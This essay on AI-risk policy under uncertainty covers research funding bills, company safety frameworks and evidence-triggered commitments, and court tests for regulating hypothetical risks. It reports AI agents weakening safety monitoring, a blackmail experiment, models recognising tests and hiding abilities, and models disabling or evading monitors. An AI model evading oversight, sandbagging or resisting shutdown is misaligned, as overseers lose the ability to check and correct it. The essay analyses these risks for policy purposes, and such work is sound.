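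Crowding out is a bigger problem when one fixed budget, or one small group of specialists, has to cover everything. Detailed preparation, such as drafting inspection procedures or a treaty for a particular machine, should therefore have to meet the higher standard of near-term possibility. That work takes officials away from problems they already have, and most of it is wasted if the machine arrives late or in another form. Open Philanthropy's doubts about early policy research were sound for the same reason. A few theorists working on off switches take almost nothing away from present causes, so their work doesn't have to meet that standard.

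### A reason for taxpayers

Governments pay to study remote dangers. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test whether it could change the asteroid's path. The mission cost about $325 million, which is easy to justify because asteroids have hit the Earth before.

A weaker reason can support a smaller programme. In 2006 the National Research Council couldn't say what Drexler's machines would eventually achieve, but it recommended funding experiments that would connect with his theoretical models. The public would have learned something whether the experiments succeeded or failed.

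Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, wants Congress to fund research on a more speculative danger. His office's summary of his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, says it concerns "the possibility that artificial intelligence will become a 'creature'" with its own objectives, rather than AI as a tool in human hands. The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. Sherman talks of spending "a few million".

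Sherman told UCLA graduates in June 2026 that he had recently introduced the bill. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. In the speech, which his office published as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he admitted that "we may luck out", because the most powerful computers don't seem to care if someone unplugs them. His claim is therefore epistemic, meaning that nobody can rule the creature out.

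That is nearly enough to justify spending a few million dollars. Five million comes to about three cents for each American tax return, so it needs much less justification than Narayanan and Kapoor demand for restricting people's freedom. But taxpayers still deserve better arguments than some of Sherman's. He says that a picture of the future that doesn't look like a science fiction film is certainly wrong. Even if that's true, it doesn't favour any particular science fiction scenario.

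Rep. Brad Sherman's best argument is about incentives. His office says that AI companies have no interest in paying for this research and that "virtually nothing" is being done about catastrophic risks. The second claim is an exaggeration, because Anthropic itself ran and published the blackmail experiment. It would be fairer to say that the companies choose what to study and publish. For example, METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic because Anthropic redacted it. Independent tests would give the public information it can't get from the companies, and people can want that whether or not they expect a creature.

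Of the bill's targets, research on self-replication and resistance to shutdown should get funding first, because researchers can test for both and Uuk and colleagues found the existing evidence on both to be thin. Self-awareness is a lower priority because there is no agreed test for it, and an AI system could copy itself or disable a monitor without being self-aware.

Another objection is that public money makes a scenario look credible, and this does happen. From the 1970s until 1995, US military and intelligence agencies spent about $20 million on psychics who claimed to see distant places, partly out of fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. An outside evaluation found that the work had never guided an intelligence operation, and the programme closed. Believers still cite the programme as evidence that the ability is real.

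The remedy is to fund research on a question whose answer could be no, and to publish the answer even if it is no. If a "threat assessment" programme's job is to prevent self-awareness, part of its conclusion is assumed from the start. Congress could fix this by requiring the programme to report tests that find nothing. The objection affects how a government should word a grant, but it doesn't mean the danger must be closer before the government funds the research.

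Sherman has also tried to attach the idea to a much larger House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) would declare it the "sense of Congress" that the government should do this research with frontier AI companies, but such a declaration provides no money. Sherman's companion amendment would widen a definition to include AI that "may possess" signs of self-awareness or ambition. That wording would suit a research topic, but a legal duty based on it could apply to almost any AI system, because nobody can prove that a system lacks such signs.

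A less dramatic bill has got further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the government. The bill would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill one week after its introduction and that it has co-sponsors from both parties. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) covers risks to national and economic security. Someone who thinks talk of creatures is silly can still vote for it, so it is easier to justify to taxpayers who disagree about the odds.

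A permanent legal basis might also help the centre keep its staff and plans. Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that the centre's director left after three months.

Britain already funds theoretical research on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, some of it from companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million. The topics include complexity theory and game theory as well as experiments on current models. Tech Policy Press reports that US agencies have committed more than $5 billion, about 250 times as much, to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. Given that difference, it is hard to argue that a few million for Sherman's programme would leave other AI work short of money, though the ratio doesn't show how much safety research should get.

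### Research that brings the danger nearer

In 2011 two teams with US government funding made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. The experiments were good evidence that it could, but they also showed other people how to make such a virus. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process for the riskiest proposals.

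Molecular manufacturing raises the same difficulty, because building parts of a nanofactory is the most convincing way to show that one is feasible. Concern about AI risk has also sped up AI development. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, five months after the grants, and people who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic. But neither company grew out of theoretical work such as proofs about off switches, so their founding is a poor reason to stop that work.

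It is a good reason to be stricter about experiments that create or improve a dangerous ability. These should meet a higher standard, near-term practical possibility. If other people will have the ability within two or three years anyway, a contained early version gives defenders time to prepare and adds little danger. If nobody else is close, the experiment may create the danger. This is Hansson's test of alternative causes, applied to research. Near-term possibility isn't sufficient, because the researchers also have to contain what they make. Containment can fail, as it did in July 2026 when the UK AI Security Institute's own test reached a stranger's software project.

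Much of the useful research on whether AI could do AI research without human help is harmless. For example, measuring how much of a company's research AI already does doesn't increase that share. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment is a harder case, because giving agents a research problem both shows how far automation has come and advances it. Several companies are close enough to automated research that the experiment probably meets the standard, and it studied how to supervise stronger models. A university with a small fraction of Anthropic's computing power could repeat it without changing how soon any company automates its research. The leading company can't assume that about its own experiments, because it has the least reason to think somebody else would soon have done them anyway, so it should have to give the strongest justification for running them.

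## Deciding on monitoring and on commitments triggered by evidence

Watching for a danger helps only if something detectable happens before the harm. Physicists can't rule out that the vacuum of space is unstable. If it is, a bubble of more stable vacuum could form somewhere and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. No signal could arrive far enough ahead of the bubble to serve as a warning, however much governments spent on detectors.

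Volcanoes are easier to monitor. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines shook and gave off gas for weeks before its major eruption on 15 June. Scientists set up five alert levels, with level 4 meaning that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, and officials widened the evacuation area as the danger grew. The US Geological Survey later estimated that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives.

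A danger is worth monitoring only if physics allows it, someone can describe a causal path from today's world to the harm, and at least one step on that path would be visible early enough for people to act. Nobody needs to be able to take the last step yet, so monitoring requires less evidence than a claim that the harm could happen soon.

Some sceptics rely on the same idea. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, granted that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone, but argued that it would first have to pass several "checkpoints". AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it couldn't do without us until mining, shipping and chipmaking were all automated. It couldn't use weapons of mass destruction unless somebody gave it control of them. They concluded that extinction by AI shouldn't be a global priority,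 partly because we would see it coming.

This supports monitoring more than it supports relaxing, because a checkpoint protects people only if somebody is watching it and has the power to intervene. These checkpoints also come late. OpenAI's agents had already weakened the company's safety monitoring in 2026, when nobody was close to automating the world's mines.

The claim that AI could do AI research without human help easily meets the standard for monitoring. Observers can track how much of the research AI does under light supervision, who chooses the projects, and how fast the models improve. By contrast, someone who fears that an unknown method will produce an AI system with unknown goals can't say what to look for, and should ask for research instead of monitoring.

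### Which risks the companies agree to track

Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find any. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that certain risks deserve this treatment partly because "there is a credible pathway to extreme harm".

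Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses this idea as an entry test. It covers a risk only if the risk is "plausible", meaning that people can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe and define at least one scenario along it that they can simulate. The risk must also meet three other criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria and credits an earlier Meta framework with helping to inspire them.

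| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pathway | Required | Required |
| Testing | Part of "plausible": people can simulate a scenario | Separate criterion, "measurable": tests closely track the potential for harm |
| Severity | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Novelty | Nobody could do it as described without general-purpose AI | Nobody could do it as described without frontier AI, using tools from, for example, 2021 |
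| Speed or permanence | People feel the harm at once or can't repair it | The same |

The main difference is in the first two rows. If a danger has a clear pathway but there is no way to simulate it, Meta would not call it "plausible", while OpenAI would call it plausible but not measurable. OpenAI's wording is better, because whether something can happen and whether we can test for it are separate questions. Readers who hear that Meta considers a risk implausible may conclude that it can't happen.

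The novelty row prevents a common mistake. If a company compared each new model only with the one before, every step could look harmless even if the total change was enormous. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, shows the total change.

These tests leave out harms that build up slowly, which Meta says it handles through other processes. They also leave out dangers that nobody has described. Meta admits that there may be such "unknown unknowns", but when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most got close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

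Betz's strict standard has the same weakness. It counts something as possible only if somebody has shown that it fits with what we know. The standard is still reasonable for deciding what to test before each release, since nobody can write a test for a danger they can't describe. But a company's list of tracked risks is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, because it can leave out a risk for lack of a test.

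Both companies have a second list for risks that don't qualify for the first. OpenAI's, called Research Categories, includes models that copy themselves, undermine their safeguards, or hide their abilities during tests ("sandbagging"). OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks. This division is sensible as long as risks can move quickly from the second list to the first. Undermining safeguards was on OpenAI's second list in April 2025, and within about eighteen months the company reported agents that had done it.

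### Watching the controls

Loss of control is hard to fit into such a test because nobody can describe the whole path from a misbehaving model to a catastrophe. Meta's first framework left it out, and Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized the company for covering only people's misuse of AI when experts already expected AI agents to be a major trend.

Meta now includes loss of control and gets around the problem by watching for the failure of two controls that many of the paths would have to get past: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. The first could fail if AI sped up AI development so much that new abilities appeared faster than the company could evaluate them, or if models' behaviour in tests stopped predicting their behaviour in use. The second could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to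 evade them.

A smoke alarm works in much the same way, since it can detect a fire without anyone predicting which appliance will start it. The approach also gives people a reason to monitor automated AI research even if they have no theory of how it would end in disaster. But Meta has to assume that permanently losing control of a powerful system would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. That assumption is good enough for deciding what to monitor, but anyone who wanted to ban a technology on that basis would have to defend it.

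### Promises with a trigger

Most frameworks turn monitoring into a conditional commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place. The danger may be only a theoretical engineering possibility when the company makes the promise. But the company has to start testing at once and prepare the safeguard before a model can do X, because good security can take months or years to build.

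In its full form, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the commitment has two measured thresholds. One is for the risk, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and the other is for the safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests it blocks. If the risk reaches its threshold, the safeguard has to reach its own. If it doesn't, the company pauses development or deployment until it does.

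OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two triggers for automated research. The "High" trigger is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model that reaches it requires stronger security. The "Critical" trigger is fully automated AI research. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

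Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2024 that people can agree on promises triggered by evidence without agreeing about the odds. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research expects to give up almost nothing by promising to stop if it does. If a promised safeguard would cost $20 billion and there is a 1% chance that the company will ever need it, the expected cost is $200 million, plus the cost of testing and preparation. The promise also avoids the mistake that Nordmann called foreshortening, because it remains conditional.

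The agreement may be weaker than it looks, though. A sceptic who signs because the trigger seems remote doesn't expect to give anything up, and may want to renegotiate when the trigger gets close. A company also has the most to lose from stopping when its models have become valuable enough to set off the trigger.

A commitment can be triggered by a model's capabilities or by the risk it poses. Capabilities are easier to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people would use a system after its release. Meta therefore starts from outcomes and assesses how much a model would contribute to them. This approach is closer to what people care about, but it requires more judgement, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

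### Acting because nobody can rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and filters meant to block help with biological and similar weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards without having determined that the model had the ability.

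Anthropic based this decision on epistemic possibility, but not only on its own ignorance. In one trial, people who had Claude Opus 4 to help them plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. That result is some evidence of danger, though writing a better plan is still far from acquiring a weapon. The precaution also had fairly limited downsides, since Anthropic could still sell the model and could relax the safeguards if later tests were reassuring.

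A "cannot rule out" standard is useful only if tests can sometimes rule the danger out. Anthropic's standard did not always lead to stricter safeguards. Anthropic ruled out the need for Level 4 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without Level 3 safeguards.

The standard becomes stricter as tests get worse. Within limits this is fair, because it gives companies a reason to build better tests, but it also tempts them to declare a danger ruled out on thin evidence. A government that used the same standard to decide which models to ban could end up banning all of them, because at present nobody fully understands any model. The standard suits inexpensive safeguards that the company can reverse.

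Activating a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it works. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. According to a blog post about the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

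### What the promises are worth in late 2026

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies may do better or worse in practice than they promise. No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many promised to act only "as appropriate" or said they "may consider" a pause, so outsiders can't tell whether they have broken those promises.

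Stelling and colleagues also found that some promises had become weaker over time without a clear justification, but not every change of wording weakens a promise. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said that if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The newer version drops those words but has much the same effect, because it lets development continue only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", a level at which the model couldn't substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The newer version is also stricter in one way, because several of its thresholds apply when a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, while the old ones applied when a model would "uniquely enable" one.

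Anthropic made the most important retreat. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the third version of its policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The remaining commitments are largely to assess the risks and publish the results. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints about the company that October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

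A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the danger might arrive anyway from a less careful company. This argument applies Hansson's test of alternative causes. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. A promise to stop that lapses once stopping becomes expensive gives the public very little protection. The company could instead have promised to stop if its main competitors did, and published the terms.

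Companies can also respond to evidence without a formal trigger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after AI agents misbehaved in 2026. This is encouraging, but the public could not have known in advance which incidents would lead to a slowdown.

Laws have begun to refer to the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the fine gives companies a reason to be vague unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain. The European Union's code of practice does set criteria for the contents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary for that code, and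 OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a second document, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. This would be a serious omission for automated AI research, which happens inside the company.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same timing problem. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for a sudden improvement in AI, or too late to do anything. The report mentions early warning systems and conditional safeguards as ways to ease the dilemma.

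Commitments triggered by evidence replace the choice between acting now and waiting with a choice about how much evidence should trigger a response. Somebody still has to make that choice, but it is easier because people can require more evidence for more burdensome measures.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model and change it. This helps researchers and small companies, but it also lets people remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it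 with thresholds and be ready to act.

That was sensible advice for 2024, but monitoring a published model may reveal that it is dangerous only after thousands of people have it. The government therefore has to watch the best closed models, which usually gain an ability some months before open ones do, and use them as an early warning.

The government followed only part of the advice. It kept collecting evidence but didn't publish a threshold at which the evidence would lead to restrictions. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI models, later tested some Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's.

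### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory monitoring in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

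Unlike a licensing law, the bill would require developers to submit their systems for testing but wouldn't require the systems to pass. Its supporters therefore don't have to show that the systems are dangerous, only that there is a plausible path to serious harm and that testing could reveal steps along it. Handing over a model's weights is still a heavy demand, because anyone who stole them from the government could run the model. The department would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

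The bill postpones the harder decision about permanent oversight. It would require a plan within 360 days of becoming law, based on the test results, with options that could include licensing and even nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a good way to gather information, but alarming results would not automatically trigger any action. Congress would have to pass another law, which could take too long.

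A year later, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. Painter (2026) told the senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. Like Sherman's bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

A Trump administration executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited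 the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The arrangement also lacks a trigger that everyone knows beforehand, which is what makes a conditional commitment useful. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government may have had good reasons for its decisions in June, but companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't judge whether it is too strict or too lax.

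Thirty days before release is also the wrong time to test for some dangers. It may be early enough to test whether a model helps people make weapons, since customers don't have the model yet. But if an AI system does AI research, the company is using it internally long before then and may never release it.

### Triggers that go off late

A trigger has to leave time for the response. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs another six months to prepare a safeguard. In the worst case, a model passes the threshold just after one test, and the safeguard is ready nine months later. The trigger therefore has to sit below the dangerous level by a margin of

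margin = pace of progress × (time between tests + time to prepare)

At the old pace, that is nine months of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the margin has to cover what would have been about 17 months of progress at the old pace. If a company speeds up after setting its trigger, the same trigger becomes less safe.

One of OpenAI's two definitions of fully automated research shows how late a trigger can come. It is met when AI has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and has sustained that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time this trigger was met. OpenAI calls this definition the lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", could be met much earlier, but people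 can argue for a long time about whether an agent is superhuman.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty in 2026. Models did so well on its best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer show improvement. Anthropic then had to rely more on judgement, and outsiders weren't always convinced. In May, METR found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. On 5 November, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay of nearly four months would allow as much progress as about seven months did before.

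Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes since February. A company may have good reason to change a threshold, for example if it learns that the old one measured the wrong thing. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to change a threshold whenever crossing it looks harmless. The trigger would then apply only to dangers the laboratories already believe in. A fair rule would keep the old threshold for any model close to it and apply the new one from the next model onwards.

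### Tests that a model can recognise

Even a well-placed trigger depends on tests that work, and a good result means much less if the model recognised the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous tendencies, and that a test catches 90% of such models while passing every harmless one. If the model passes, the chance of danger falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1%

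Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well. The test catches only 18% of them, and a model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, so the company learns almost nothing from the same result. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The companies know about the problem. METR (2026) raised it in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra adds that developers may have unintentionally trained their models to do well on the tests, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She thinks much of the talk about verifying companies' commitments is premature, because the companies don't yet make claims precise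 enough to verify.

If a model may be hiding its capabilities, OpenAI can reasonably find a way to draw out its full ability or assume a cautious upper limit. This is harder for tendencies, because the cautious assumption is that the model will misbehave whenever it can. The safeguards then have to work against a model that is trying to defeat them. Such safeguards take a lot of work, but they don't depend on the model being honest in a test.

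METR's review of October 2026 shows how little present methods can establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

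The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. They didn't find that the risk was high. But if a monitoring system might miss a higher risk, the absence of alerts is weak evidence of safety. And if the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, that reason for confidence weakens as they improve. Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. Anyone who finds low risk on those grounds should name the abilities that would overturn the finding, and the finding should expire when the company starts using a substantially stronger model, even if that model has passed every test.

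## What courts require before a hypothetical risk may be regulated

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. A binding rule also applies to people who reject the argument for it, and they can challenge it in court. Judges have therefore had to decide what a government needs beyond the claim that a harm could happen. The leading cases concern animal feed, beef and factory air, so none settles what a government may do about AI. But in these cases judges explain more openly than most people arguing about AI what kind of possibility justifies forcing people to do something.

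### Antibiotics in animal feed

The European Union's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, and they don't define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines for applying it to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. Under these guidelines, the principle applies only after a potentially harmful effect has been identified and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but still can't determine the risk with enough certainty.

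If the evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern", a government may act, even if only a credible minority of scientists is worried. It may also decide to do nothing, pay for research or warn the public. A binding measure has to be proportionate and consistent with the treatment of similar risks, and the government has to compare the costs of acting and not acting. It also has to review the measure as the science develops, but there is no fixed deadline, so a provisional ban can last for decades if the scientific question stays unresolved.

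The best-known test of these ideas was a dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. It is a streptogramin, a class of antibiotics that doctors can use against some human infections. The worry was that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Denmark's own veterinary laboratory accepted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors weren't using streptogramins yet, but Denmark banned the additive anyway.

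The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said the Danish data didn't justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

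According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled in September 2002 that regulators don't need conclusive proof that a risk is real or that the harm would be serious. But they may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. They need a risk assessment that considers how probable the harm is and how bad it would be, even if missing data makes it incomplete.

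The court ruled against Pfizer. Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, but the court answered that resistance had appeared worldwide and was "virtually irreversible". Pfizer also argued that new antibiotics could replace the old ones and that resistant bacteria infected only people with weak immune systems. The court replied that doctors need a choice of antibiotics and that the Council was entitled to protect the most vulnerable patients. Three studies supported a link between the feed and resistance in people. The Council didn't have to wait for better studies, because waiting until the harm occurred would defeat the purpose of a precaution.

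The court thus let the Council protect a use of streptogramins that was still mostly in the future. The United States approved Synercid, a streptogramin drug for people with resistant infections, in 1999, the year after the Council's decision.

Critics say that judges apply the test so loosely that it hardly limits EU institutions. The Pfizer case partly supports them. The Council could depart from its committee's advice as long as its reasons were of comparable scientific quality to the committee's, and the court would intervene only over a manifest error. The court held that the committee's brief remark about the rats wasn't a proper scientific opinion, but excused the Council for acting without one. In a companion case about bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, the Commission hadn't consulted the committee about that product, and the court still upheld the ban. Segnana defends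 this deference, arguing that scientists can estimate a risk but only politicians answerable to voters should decide whether to accept it.

Some measures do fail the test. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Denmark for keeping foods with added vitamins off the market unless Danes had a nutritional need for them. Denmark had applied a blanket policy without showing that each product posed a real risk. The critics would point out that this was a national measure, and that judges examine those more strictly than the EU's own.

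### Hormones in beef

The EU did worse before the World Trade Organization (WTO), which enforces trade agreements between governments. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained that this kept out their beef without scientific grounds. The WTO's agreement on food safety requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment.

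In January 1998, in a case about hormones given to cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished a risk that people can assess from "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will never harm anybody. Theoretical uncertainty isn't enough to justify a ban. But the Appellate Body didn't require the risk to reach a minimum size or the assessment to give a number. It also said the relevant risk is the one in "the real world where people live and work and die", which includes the risk that farmers will misuse the hormones.

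The EU lost because its evidence wasn't specific enough. Its studies showed that hormones of this kind could cause cancer, but provided little evidence about the residues in meat, and the EU hadn't properly assessed the risks of misusing the hormones. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that hormone-treated meat would give breast cancer to about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because it wasn't based on any study of such residues and other studies contradicted it. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade is far larger, but it would be open to the same objection.

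The agreement also allows provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, if the government looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU hadn't relied on that exception. It kept the ban after losing, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs on European goods.

### Benzene in the workplace

The US Supreme Court set a stricter test in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical found in petrol and used in many industrial processes. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or below, so it relied on a general policy that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and chose the lowest limit industry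 could meet.

The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, said that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers with a "significant risk" and that a lower one would reduce it. If a glass of chlorinated water has a one in a billion chance of giving someone a fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly isn't significant. If regularly breathing petrol fumes has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. OSHA didn't need certainty to make its finding and could lean towards caution.

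Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. In 1987 OSHA produced the calculation the court had demanded. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, and it restored the limit of 1 part per million. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above that limit during the delay would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people. The court's demand led to a much better argument for the same rule, but the delay probably led to some deaths.

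The benzene decision interprets a single statute about workplaces, so it limits an agency but not Congress. Congress faces an easier test for most economic laws. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If Congress passed one of the AI bills now before it, a company that argued only that the danger was speculative would probably lose, though it could still object on other grounds, such as free speech. That makes it more important for legislators to ask for evidence themselves.

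### The tests beside the four kinds of possibility

None of these tests mentions the four kinds of possibility by name, but how they would apply to each is fairly clear. The table gives one interpretation of whether a harm that is possible in each sense could support a binding rule.

| Test | Logical | Physical | Theoretical engineering | Near-term practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines (2000) | No | No | Perhaps, with scientific grounds for concern | Yes, if the rule is proportionate |
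| Pfizer (2002) | No | No | Perhaps, if studies support the path to harm | Yes, even on incomplete evidence |
| EC–Hormones (1998) | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the assessment is specific |
| Benzene (1980) | No | No | No | Only if the risk is significant and the rule would reduce it |

The third column is the least certain because the products in all these disputes were already in use, so no judge had to rule on something that nobody could build. The judges mainly wanted evidence of harm, which is separate from feasibility because something can be easy to build and still be harmless.

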